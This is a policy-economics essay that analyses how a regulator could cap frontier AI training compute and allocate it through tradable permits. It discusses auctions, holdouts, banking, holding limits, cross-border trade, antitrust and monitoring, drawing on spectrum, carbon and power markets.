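With 400 developers, a regulator could set the price at $2bn and ignore the two leftover units, or it could make buyers pay for them. The economists Paul Milgrom and Mitchell Watt designed a mechanism in which buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, and the difference covers the supply that nobody takes. *Yquilibrium* (2023) reports that the value lost under this mechanism falls roughly in proportion to the number of participants. *Solving Large-Scale Electricity Market Pricing Problems in Polynomial Time* (2023) discusses the same mechanism for power markets.

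Suppose the sellers are investors with no use for permits. In the market with 1,000 units, buyers pay $2bn for each of 998 units and the sellers receive $1.996bn for each of 1,000. With ten units, only B buys at $2bn, so the sellers receive $1bn per unit and half the cap goes unused. Milgrom and Watt's idea is very good for a market with hundreds of buyers, but a market under a cap on frontier runs would have perhaps a dozen.

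### When A can also train a smaller model

The market clears if A can also choose a smaller run. Suppose A could use the methods described earlier to cut its run from six units to five, and the smaller model would be worth $10bn. At $2bn per unit, A breaks even with either run, so it is willing to buy five units. B buys five and makes $1bn, while C and D stay out. The two runs are together worth $21bn, as much as the best fractional plan.

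This works only if the smaller model is worth at least $10bn. At $9bn, A and B would still be the best pair, with a total of $20bn, but no single price would produce that result, because any price low enough for A to want the five-unit run would make the six-unit run more attractive to A.

A ceiling of five units makes clearing easier because it rules out the six-unit run. A's smaller run then has to be worth only $9bn. If it is worth $10bn, any price between $1.8bn and $2bn clears the market.

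One developer with one extra option is enough to fix the market in the example. The regulator should therefore ask developers for several run sizes, each with its own value, before concluding that the market can't work. Losing a sixth of its compute would raise reducible loss by about 3% for A, as it would for D, but A knows better than the regulator whether the smaller model would be worth five-sixths as much.

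### Stuck with part of a run

So far the developers have faced one announced price. In practice B would probably buy its permits from several sellers and could end up with only some of the permits it needs, a risk economists call the exposure problem.

Say B has bought four units at $2bn each, and the only seller left asks $5bn for the fifth. B would then pay $13bn in total for a run worth $11bn. But B has already spent the $8bn and has no use for only four units, so paying another $5bn for an $11bn run looks worthwhile. B could instead sell the four units to C, which would pay at most $7.2bn. B loses $2bn if it buys the fifth unit and at least $0.8bn if it sells the four. A cautious developer will foresee this risk and may not start buying at all, even if there are enough permits at a good price.

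Prices can also change between the first purchase and the last. Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost twice as much to rent in May 2026 as in February, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. If permit prices doubled after B had bought half the permits it needed, the other half would cost as much as B had expected to pay for the entire run.

An auction with a rising price protects a buyer from being left with permits for only part of a run, but it can waste permits. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025) describes such an auction for computing resources. In each round, users state how much they want at the current prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of any resource for which demand exceeds supply. The auction ends when no resource is in excess demand. Everyone pays the same price for the same resource.

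With the four developers, D drops out at $1.5bn, C at $1.8bn and A at $2bn. The auction ends with B holding five units and the other five unsold. This allocation is worth $11bn, 43% less than the best possible one. The regulator could then offer the unsold units to C at a lower price and raise the total value to $18.2bn. But the next year, developers would expect a second sale and wait for it.

### Stuck behind the last seller

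Free allocation creates a holdout problem. With equal shares of 2.5 units, A needs another 3.5 and C another 1.5. Those five units are everything B and D hold, so if either refuses to sell, A and C can't both train.

The table shows how much the group would lose if one developer kept its permits to itself. The other three would have 7.5 units.

| Developer that refuses | Best runs for the other three | Their value | Fall from $19.2bn |
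|---|---|---|---|
| A | C and D | $11.7bn | $7.5bn |
| B | A | $12bn | $7.2bn |
| C | A | $12bn | $7.2bn |
| D | A | $12bn | $7.2bn |

Each developer can argue that its cooperation is worth more than $7bn. Those claims add up to $29.1bn, but the runs produce only $19.2bn. Even D, which can't do anything with 2.5 units, can argue for $7.2bn. Negotiations like this can easily drag on past the date A wanted to start training.

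B has a better alternative to selling than D does, because it can buy any other developer's share and carry out its own run, worth $11bn. A and C therefore have to offer B a lot for its permits. In every deal that no smaller group could improve on, B gets far more than D. One such deal leaves B with $7.2bn and each of the others with $4bn, which means A and C pay B $2.88bn per unit and D $1.6bn per unit for identical permits.

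Montgomery opens his paper with a related problem in earlier work by Kenneth Arrow, who imagined a separate market for each kind of pollution, each polluter and each person harmed. Each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so nothing would make them agree on a competitive price. A common market for identical permits normally solves this because buyers can switch sellers. But a buyer whose plan needs every permit must deal with every holder and can't switch. The initial allocation then affects who trains, which Montgomery's result had ruled out.

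An auction of the whole cap avoids the holdout problem, because the regulator is the only seller and has no reason to block a sale. If politicians have already promised developers free permits, the law can require developers to offer those permits in the auction and let them collect the proceeds. California does this with its electric utilities, which receive free carbon allowances but must offer them at the state's auctions.

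### Bids for a whole package

A package auction, also called a combinatorial auction, lets developers bid for the quantity they need. It would work like this:

1. Each developer submits sealed bids for whole quantities. A might bid $12bn for six units or $10bn for five, on the condition that it can win only one of the two.
2. The regulator finds the combination of bids with the highest total value that fits within the cap.
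3. The winners pay according to a rule that the regulator announced in advance, and the losers pay nothing.

B can't end up with four units, so it can safely bid its full value. With one bid from each developer, the regulator picks A and C.

The payment rule matters a great deal. If winners pay what they bid, they will bid less than their run is worth, and a developer that guesses badly may lose to a less valuable run. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule removes this temptation by making each winner pay for what it takes away from the others:

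payment = best total without the winner − value of the other winners' runs

Without A, the best pair would be B and C, worth $18.2bn. C's run is worth $7.2bn, so A pays the difference, $11bn. Without C, the best pair would be A and D, worth $16.5bn. A's run is worth $12bn, so C pays $4.5bn.

This rule also rewards A for revealing that it can train a smaller model. If A submits both bids, it wins five units alongside B and pays $18.2bn − $11bn = $7.2bn. Its profit rises from $1bn to $2.8bn.

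The prices look unfair. When A hides its smaller run, it pays $1.83bn per unit, while C pays $1.13bn per unit for the same kind of permit. B offered $2.2bn per unit and got nothing. The regulator can explain that B's run would leave too little room for another valuable one, but B's lawyers will still ask why a lower bid won.

B can also weaken a competitor without paying anything. If it bids $11.9bn instead of $11bn, A and C still win, but A pays $0.9bn more. B risks bidding above $12bn, though, and winning a run for more than the run is worth to it.

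Package bids can also disadvantage small bidders. Suppose a fifth developer offers $18.5bn for all ten units. A and C would together pay up to $19.2bn, but in an auction where winners pay their bids, each bids low and hopes the other will bid enough for both to win. If A offers $11bn and C $7bn, their $18bn total loses to a less valuable run. A ceiling on run size helps because it prevents anyone from using ten units for one model.

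### What happened in spectrum auctions

Governments have auctioned radio spectrum since the 1990s. Spectrum buyers face a similar problem, because a phone company may need licences for neighbouring regions or frequencies before it can run a good network.

The Netherlands sold mobile frequencies in 1998 as two large lots and 16 small ones. A newcomer could buy a large lot and have enough for a network, or try to collect several small lots and risk getting too few. The large lots sold for more than twice as much per megahertz as the small ones. Bidders apparently paid that premium to avoid ending up with too little spectrum.

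Later auctions often allowed package bids, which solved this problem but produced some strange prices. In Switzerland's 2012 auction, Sunrise paid about 482 million francs and Orange about 155 million, although each won 160 megahertz. The frequencies weren't identical, but the difference came mostly from the payment rule and rivals' bids. Austria's auction a year later raised about €2bn. The regulator blamed the high prices on companies that bid for very large packages to push out competitors, as B might do to A.

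Bidders in simpler auctions can use their bids to signal to each other. In a US auction in 1997, most bids were in whole thousands of dollars. U S West, which was competing with McLeod for licence number 378 in Rochester, Minnesota, bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to the Rochester licence and stopped competing for it. Four AI developers that meet in the same auction every year would have many chances to learn to signal this way, so sealed bids are safer than open rounds.

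The US also found a way to deal with holdouts. In 2016 and 2017 its telecommunications regulator bought frequencies from television stations for about $10bn and sold them to phone companies and others for almost $20bn. It needed a continuous band, so a single station in the middle could have held out for a very high price. Congress had let the regulator assign new channels to stations that didn't sell, so it didn't need any particular station to sell.

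A compute regulator can't bypass D in the same way if A and C need all ten units. The regulator could have the power to buy permits at a price set in advance when a holder would otherwise block a run. That price should be high enough to compensate the seller, or developers will be reluctant to hold permits.

### Auctions for GPU time

Milgrom, who won a Nobel prize for his work on auctions, wants to use package bids for computing time. In July 2025 his company Auctionomics announced a compute market with OneChronos, which runs a trading system for US shares. The companies plan to let customers agree now on the price and quantity of compute they will receive later. Eventually, customers could bid on bundles that combine compute with electricity and energy storage. The system would also monitor for attempts to manipulate the market.

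In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*, Salmon (2025) gives examples of bids customers might make. One customer may need uninterrupted time, while another may be willing to pause if someone else urgently wants the same data centre. A third may prefer B200 chips but accept more hours on H100s for a little less money. Customers would describe what they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent would turn that into a detailed bid.

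Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that the designers spent much of their time defining exactly what is for sale, but Milgrom wouldn't explain the unit they had settled on, and OneChronos declined to name any participants. After the article came out, another company, Compute Exchange, claimed that it had already held an auction of GPU time. All this shows that experienced designers think package auctions can work for compute, but it isn't evidence that they do.

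GPU time is also much harder to auction than permits, because every hour on every type of chip is a separate good. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (2025) describes users with budgets, deadlines and minimum run lengths. Computing exact prices for matching them to suppliers in real time is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The paper therefore finds prices separately, without solving the whole matching problem. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* adopts a rising-price auction because the usual package auctions take too much computation and don't give uniform prices.

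A permit auction has one good and a handful of bidders. If four developers each submit one bid, there are 16 combinations of accepted bids, few enough to check by hand. With forty developers there are about a trillion, but because the permits are identical, a computer can find the best combination almost immediately by building up the answer one permit at a time. It is harder for the developers to work out what each size of run is worth before they have trained the model.

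### All-or-nothing orders at one price

Power exchanges in Europe have a simpler remedy. A power station that is expensive to start can submit a block order, which the exchange must accept in full or reject. Everyone in the same price zone pays or receives the same price for a given period. The exchange never accepts a block order that would lose money at that price, but it may reject one that would have made money.

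A regulator running the permit market under these rules would accept the orders from A and C and charge both $1.8bn per unit. A would make a profit of $1.2bn, C would break even, and the regulator would sell all ten units for $18bn. It would reject B's order, even though B was willing to pay more than $1.8bn per unit.

Identical prices are easier to defend than those of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, and all-or-nothing orders remove the exposure problem. But they give A a reason to hide its smaller run. If A admits that a five-unit run is worth $10bn to it, the market clears at $2bn a unit and A makes no profit. If A claims that it needs six units, it keeps its $1.2bn profit and shuts out B, which costs the group $1.8bn ($21bn minus $19.2bn). A regulator using this method should therefore require bids for several run sizes, though A could still understate what its smaller model is worth.

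### Side payments

*Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (2022) proves that in markets without start-up costs or other indivisibilities, some set of prices always supports the best allocation, even when a network links the markets. But power stations have start-up costs, and many can't run below a minimum output. American grid operators choose which stations to run, set a price for electricity, and pay extra to stations that would otherwise lose money.

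Suppose a power station spends $2,000 to start up and $30 on fuel for each of 100 megawatt-hours, for a total of $5,000. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour it earns $4,000, so the market operator pays it another $1,000 and recovers that money through a charge on other users of the market.

A compute regulator could likewise choose A and C, set the price at $2bn, and compensate any buyer that does worse than it would by making its own choice at that price. C pays $8bn for a run worth $7.2bn, so it needs $0.8bn back. B would have bought at $2bn and made $1bn. Compensating both costs $1.8bn, exactly the gap between whole and fractional runs. Other prices require more compensation. At $1.8bn, C needs none, but B needs $2bn for the profit it lost.

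The regulator can afford this compensation, as it collects $20bn from the permits, but there are reasons not to pay B. American grid operators normally cover the losses of stations they tell to run, but compensate only some of the stations they leave out. Paying B for not training would encourage it to exaggerate the value of its run. If B claimed $11.9bn, its compensation would rise from $1bn to $1.9bn, and A and C would still be the best pair. Developers with no serious plan to train might apply too. The regulator could refund C and pay B nothing, provided the law also stops B from buying permits at the posted price.

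### A reserve in the regulator's hands

The regulator can also keep a reserve of permits to handle any mismatch between supply and demand. This works well with the ceiling of five units, where B and C want nine units in total at any price between $1.5bn and $1.8bn. The regulator sells nine at, say, $1.6bn and keeps the tenth. The best pair of runs then goes ahead without a package auction, and both buyers pay the same price.

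Without the ceiling, the reserve would have to be much larger. At a price just above $2bn, the developers want five units, so the regulator would have to hold back half the cap. At a price just below $2bn, they want 11. Selling an 11th unit would allow A and B to train for a total of $23bn, but it would break the cap unless the regulator took the unit from a later year. A reserve therefore has to come out of the cap, and it can be small only when demand happens to stop just short of the total.

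A small reserve helps with exposure too. California holds back some carbon allowances and sells them at preset prices when the market price is high. A compute regulator could hold back half a unit and sell it, at perhaps $2.5bn per unit, to developers that already have at least 90% of what their run needs. B could then start buying with some confidence, because if it reached 4.5 units and the last seller asked $5bn for the remaining half unit, B could buy it from the regulator for $1.25bn.

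The reserve's price has to be well above the normal market price, or developers will deliberately buy too few permits and rely on the reserve. Two developers may also need the reserve in the same year, and if each is half a unit short, a reserve of half a unit can cover only one of them. The regulator should say in advance who goes first. A reserve that goes unused every year has the same effect as a lower cap, so the regulator should also sell whatever remains early enough for someone else to use it.

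## Set limits on trade and watch for failure

A developer that can't buy enough permits in one year may want to save the ones it has for the next. B receives 2.5 units a year under the equal split, so two years' permits would cover its five-unit run. But if all four developers save their first year's permits, they enter the second year with 10 old units and 10 new ones, and may lawfully use all 20 that year despite the yearly cap of 10.

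### Saving and borrowing permits

Saving permits for later use, which economists call banking, has a good record in pollution control. The US Acid Rain Program let power stations save allowances without limit. They cut sulphur dioxide early and had saved about 11.6 million allowances by the end of 1999, more than a full year's supply. When the limits tightened in 2000, they emitted about 11.2 million tons against roughly 10 million new allowances. Emissions exceeded the new allowances by only about 12% because hundreds of plants drew on their savings at different times.

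Four developers would withdraw their saved permits in blocks of three to five units. B, C and D could all train in the second year, using 12 units, and if A settled for a five-unit model, the total would reach 17. Evaluators who had prepared for two frontier runs would have to assess four. Saved permits also allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If these improvements double the value of compute every nine months, a unit saved for a year can train a model as capable as 2.5 units could have trained when the regulator issued the permit.

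The regulator can make saved permits expire, limit how many of them developers can use, or make each one cover less compute. A US programme that capped nitrogen oxide emissions from 2003 to 2008 combined the last two. If the total number of saved permits exceeded 10% of the coming season's cap, companies could use only some of theirs at full value, and the rest counted for half. Nobody knew how many would count in full until the regulator had added up everyone's saved permits, so saved permits sold for less than new ones.

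The table applies these rules to the second year, after all four developers have saved everything in the first.

| Rule for saved permits | Units B can use | Units all four can use |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 20 |
| Lose 20% of their value a year | 4.5 | 18 |
| Nitrogen oxides rule | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| Lose 60% of their value a year | 3.5 | 14 |
| Total withdrawals of two units, shared equally | 3 | 12 |
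| Expire at the end of the year | 2.5 | 10 |

A discount of 60% a year on saved permits roughly cancels the gain from better algorithms. But B could then never save enough for its run, because its savings would level off at about 4.2 units. With a 20% discount, it would have 6.1 units in the third year. Letting permits expire after two years wouldn't lower the second-year peak, but it would stop the developers from saving 30 units by the third year.

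B can complete its run in two ways without breaking the yearly cap. It can train on 2.5 units this year, save a checkpoint and continue next year, although its design will be out of date by then. Or it can swap permits with C, which gives B 2.5 units in the first year and gets B's 2.5 units in the second. If D makes the same trade with A, each developer gets five units in one of the two years, and the yearly total stays at 10.

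The swap works only if the regulator issues next year's permits in advance, marked with the year. C then receives them on the day of the swap and doesn't have to trust B to hand them over later. C still bears the risk of a lower cap. If the cap fell to eight units and every permit shrank in proportion, C's five units would become four, just enough for its run.

Borrowing from the regulator is more dangerous than saving. If every developer borrowed all of next year's permits, together they could use 20 units in the first year and would owe the second year's entire supply. They would then have a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap, and a bankrupt developer would repay nothing. The EU's carbon market allowed limited borrowing in its early years. Plants received each year's permits in February and didn't have to cover the previous year's emissions until the end of April, so they could use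 the new permits for the old emissions. A compute regulator could allow the same for small overruns, such as C's extra 0.4 units, and charge interest in permits.

A developer could partly get around expiry by using its expiring permits in December to generate data for the next year's training. Lifland and colleagues warn of something similar under a training pause, when companies might generate data early and use it once training resumes. The December compute would at least count towards the current year's cap, so expiry at year-end, with dated swaps and perhaps a small carry-over, still seems the best rule for frontier permits.

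### How much may one developer hold?

Robert Hahn showed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) why a permit market with one dominant company can fail. Suppose the company receives F permits and uses x, while many small companies use the rest and take the price as given. The more the dominant company uses, the fewer remain for the others and the higher the price P(x). The company does best where its benefit from one more permit, v(x), satisfies:

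v(x) = P(x) + P′(x) × (x − F)

P′(x) is the rise in price when the company uses one more permit. If the company receives exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market, the last term is zero and the outcome is efficient. If it receives more, it sells too few in order to keep the price up. If it receives fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price down.

In a numerical example, the cap is 10 units that companies can use in any amount, with v(x) = 4 − 0.4x and P(x) = 0.4x, both in billions of dollars.

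| Dominant company's allocation | Units it uses | Trade | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Buys 2 | $1.6bn |
| 5 | 5 | None | $2.0bn |
| 8 | 6 | Sells 2 | $2.4bn |

In a competitive market, the company would use five units however many it received, so it would trade three units instead of two in the first and last cases. Trading only two loses $0.4bn of value in each of those cases.

The company in Hahn's model cares only about the price of permits. An AI developer may also want to keep a rival from training, a motive that Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder added to the theory in 1989. If B held the five units for its run and bought two more at $1.8bn each, only three would remain, too few for C to train. D could still carry out its three-unit run, but B might well pay the $3.6bn to avoid competing with C's larger model.

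A holding limit prevents this, but it has to leave room for a whole run. Call the limit L, the cap K and the largest permitted run r. A developer must be able to hold enough for its own run, and what remains must be enough for someone else's:

r ≤ L ≤ K − r

Both conditions can hold only if the cap is at least twice the largest run. With a cap of 10 units and a ceiling of five, the limit has to be exactly five. Before the regulator set the ceiling, A needed six units, so no limit would have worked. To stop two developers from blocking a third by acting together, the cap would have to be at least three times the largest run.

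Limits from carbon markets are much tighter. California bars any company from buying more than 25% of the allowances in an auction. Here that would be 2.5 units, half of what B needs for its run. California also limits how many allowances a company may hold, but exempts some that the company has set aside for its own emissions. A compute regulator could similarly exempt permits blocked for an approved run, and take those permits back if training didn't begin by a set date. B might register a run it didn't seriously plan to carry out to get the exemption, so the regulator should require proof that B has the chips. It should also count the permits a company has already used that year toward the holding limit, along with those it still holds.

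Companies can also get around a limit by buying in other names. The US Treasury limited each bidder to 35% of the notes sold at an auction, but in February 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers bid for the maximum three times, once for itself and twice in the names of customers who hadn't authorised it. It got 57% of the notes. A compute regulator would need to know who really owned each account and who had lent the money to buy its permits.

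### Singapore's car certificates

Banning resale is a blunter remedy for hoarding. Since 1990, Singapore has required a certificate of entitlement to register a new car, and the government auctions a limited number of these certificates. Buyers could at first resell most of them, but after complaints that speculators were driving up prices, the government made most car certificates non-transferable in 1991.

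Prices kept rising anyway. In December 1994 a certificate for a luxury car cost S$110,500. Speculators may have raised the early prices somewhat, but the main cause was probably that many people wanted cars and the quota was small.

Singapore's ban on resale did little harm because each buyer needed one whole certificate and could get it at the auction. A developer that had to assemble five units from several allocations could not do so under such a ban. For compute, a limit on holdings and a deadline for use are better than a ban on resale.

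### Trade across borders

Christoph gives the usual case for free trade, that the market moves scarce compute to its most valuable uses. Closing borders to trade can lose some of that value. In the example, A and B are in the same country, while C and D are each alone in theirs. If permits can't cross a border, A can sell its 2.5 units to B, but C and D can't trade theirs. Half the cap goes unused, and B's run is worth $11bn, compared with $18.2bn when C can buy from D. A country with no developer would also lose the income from selling its share.

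Governments may still refuse to let permits go to the highest bidder, because that bidder could be a company backed by a hostile state, and its bid would not show how safely it would train models. Harithas (2025) similarly argues in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that companies will build data centres where power is cheap, obstacles are few and incentives are generous, and that the US government may not consider those countries reliable or well protected from China.

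Supporters of trade can reply that the ceiling applies to every buyer, so buying permits doesn't make a training run above it legal. That won't reassure a government whose main worry is that a rival will catch up. Closing the permit market also doesn't stop a developer from moving abroad, unless the other country's allocation is fixed too.

A compromise is to allow cross-border permit sales only for training runs in approved data centres. Under a similar provision in the withdrawn US chip rule, Rhodium Group explains, countries could get around their quotas by working with cloud companies that the US government had vetted. But vetting has to continue after the sale. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. The affair prompted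 a push in Congress for stricter export controls, so a law that let companies sell training rights freely abroad would probably get little support there.

The same compute may be more dangerous after a permit is sold to a developer under weaker safety rules. Governments could allow sales only to developers under equal or stricter rules. Permits would then cost no more in the strict country than in the lax one, apart from trading costs, because holders in the lax country would sell across the border whenever the strict country's price was higher. Developers in the lax country could end up paying more, which would give them a reason to want stricter rules. Countries would need to agree on which rules were stricter, and Christoph's proposal that they recognise one another's audits would help.

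The most restrictive option is to let holders sell only to the regulator. It could buy D's 2.5 units at a preset $1.6bn each and sell C the 1.5 it needs. The regulator would see every transfer and could refuse to sell to a dangerous buyer. But it would have to choose the price, and if it set the price too low, D would keep its permits and C couldn't train. I expect the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits for sales within one country, but rival states may accept no other kind of trade.

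### Competition law

Developers can't solve the allocation problem by agreeing on a cap among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the "rule of reason", but they condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a pact to slow AI development could fall into that group. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that companies coordinate on several limits, including one on the amount of training compute.

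A safety motive may not make an agreement between companies legal. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead adds that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

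Some lawyers disagree, including David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he believes that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition. He thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that supports a legitimate joint project. No court seems to have tested this argument on an AI pause, and a company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it caused.

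AI companies that agree to slow down already risk being sued. In September 2026, paying subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei published an essay calling for it, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

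Developers have to obey a cap that Congress enacts, whether or not they agree with one another. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at set thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Informal encouragement from officials gives much weaker protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from liability for fixing prices merely because government employees might have known about it and approved.

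Congress has considered narrower help. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt, and the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) deals with sharing information about the risks of frontier models. Sharing such information is easier to defend than coordinating training budgets or the pace of development, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The article also quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a criticism that would apply well to permits allocated by past use.

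Even under a public cap, developers would break the law if they rigged their bids or agreed not to sell to a newcomer. Agreeing to use only eight of the 10 units would also be legally risky. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1bn for agreeing not to do better on emissions than the law required. The swap described above is risky too, because A and B would train in one year and C and D in the next, which looks like rivals dividing up a market. The permit law should explicitly authorise such swaps and have the regulator match the parties, so that they don't negotiate directly.

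### A permit price near zero

The EU's carbon market began in 2005 with a three-year trial phase. Governments had little reliable data and depended heavily on companies' forecasts of their own emissions. In April 2006 a permit for one tonne cost about €30. The first verified figures then showed that plants had emitted roughly 4% less in 2005 than their permits allowed. The price halved within weeks, and by the end of 2007 a permit cost a few cents.

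Companies couldn't carry trial-phase permits into the next phase, so any surplus was about to become worthless, while permits for 2008 cost more than €20. Letting companies save permits would have supported the price, but it would also have carried the surplus forward. That happened after the second phase, when saving was allowed and the surplus grew to around two billion permits. Since 2019 the EU has withheld permits from auctions when the surplus is too large. Christoph notes that emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47% since it began, so an early price crash doesn't necessarily make a scheme fail.

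A compute regulator can measure the same thing by comparing permits issued with verified use and by publishing the average price. But a low price is harder to interpret when buyers need enough permits for a whole run. In the example, after B and C buy their permits, D's spare unit is worth nothing, even though both A and D want to train. The regulator should therefore also track how many approved runs are waiting for permits. If the price is near zero and no runs are waiting, the cap is too loose.

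Lowering the cap then has uneven effects. A cut from 10 units to nine removes D's spare unit but doesn't stop any run. A further cut to eight forces the regulator to replace C with D, which costs $2.7bn. A minimum price also has uneven effects. At $1.7bn per unit it changes nothing, but at $1.9bn C drops out and the regulator sells only five units.

### Fractions nobody can use

To measure the share of permits that are stranded, the regulator can add up every holding smaller than its owner's smallest registered run and divide the total by the cap. With equal shares and no trade, the result is 100%. After B and C have bought what they need, it is 10%.

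The regulator could buy these remnants late in the year and sell them as one lot, but developers might then delay buying in the hope of a bargain. If the lot is still too small for a run, the regulator could carry it forward. If one unit went unused each year, it would have 12 units in the third year, enough for B, C and D to train together, with a combined value of $22.7bn. But this would exceed the yearly cap by 20%, so the regulator would have to state in advance how much it may carry over.

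### Runs just under a limit

Tax economists look for people who adjust their income to stay below a threshold by counting how many fall just under it. A regulator can do the same with training runs. Suppose runs below 10^24 FLOP need no permits. If the regulator finds about 20 runs in each 10^23 FLOP band up to 9 × 10^23, 45 in the band just below the threshold, and almost none just above it, about 25 of those 45 runs are probably there because of the rule. Some developers will have trained slightly smaller models, which does no harm. Others may have split larger runs, which the rules for adding up fragments should catch.

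This method doesn't work at the ceiling, where there may be only two runs a year. A developer that plans a run of 4.9 units is obeying the law. The regulator should compare the developer's reported FLOP with its chip logs, and check whether the developer keeps training the same model afterwards.

Lowering the exemption threshold moves the cluster to the new threshold and brings more universities and small companies under the law. The annual exemption described earlier is better because a company owes permits only for its use above the exempt amount, which removes the jump in permits owed at the threshold. Large developers also get the exempt amount free, so the regulator has to deduct it from the cap.

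### Permits in few hands

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Four developers with equal shares give an index of 2,500. If trade leaves B with five units, C with four and D with one, the index rises to 4,200. US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so even an equal split would trigger a warning at that threshold every year.

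Two other measures are more useful. The regulator can check who carried out the frontier runs over the past five years, since it is less worrying if B and C won once than if they won every time. It can also remove each holder's permits in turn and check whether the planned runs still fit within the remaining permits. Electricity regulators use a similar test to find power stations that the grid can't do without.

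Setting permits aside for newcomers helps only if the reserve is large enough. A reserve of two units would leave eight for the four existing developers. That would again cost them $2.7bn, and a newcomer that needed four units still couldn't train. The regulator could instead reserve five units every third year. Existing developers would lose a whole run in that year, though, and one of them might finance the newcomer to get that run back.

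Governments could also auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens, as Plan A would do with permits for chips and robots. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that this spreads the income while leaving the capital with a narrow group of owners. A dividend can make the public more tolerant of concentration, but B and C would still decide what to train.
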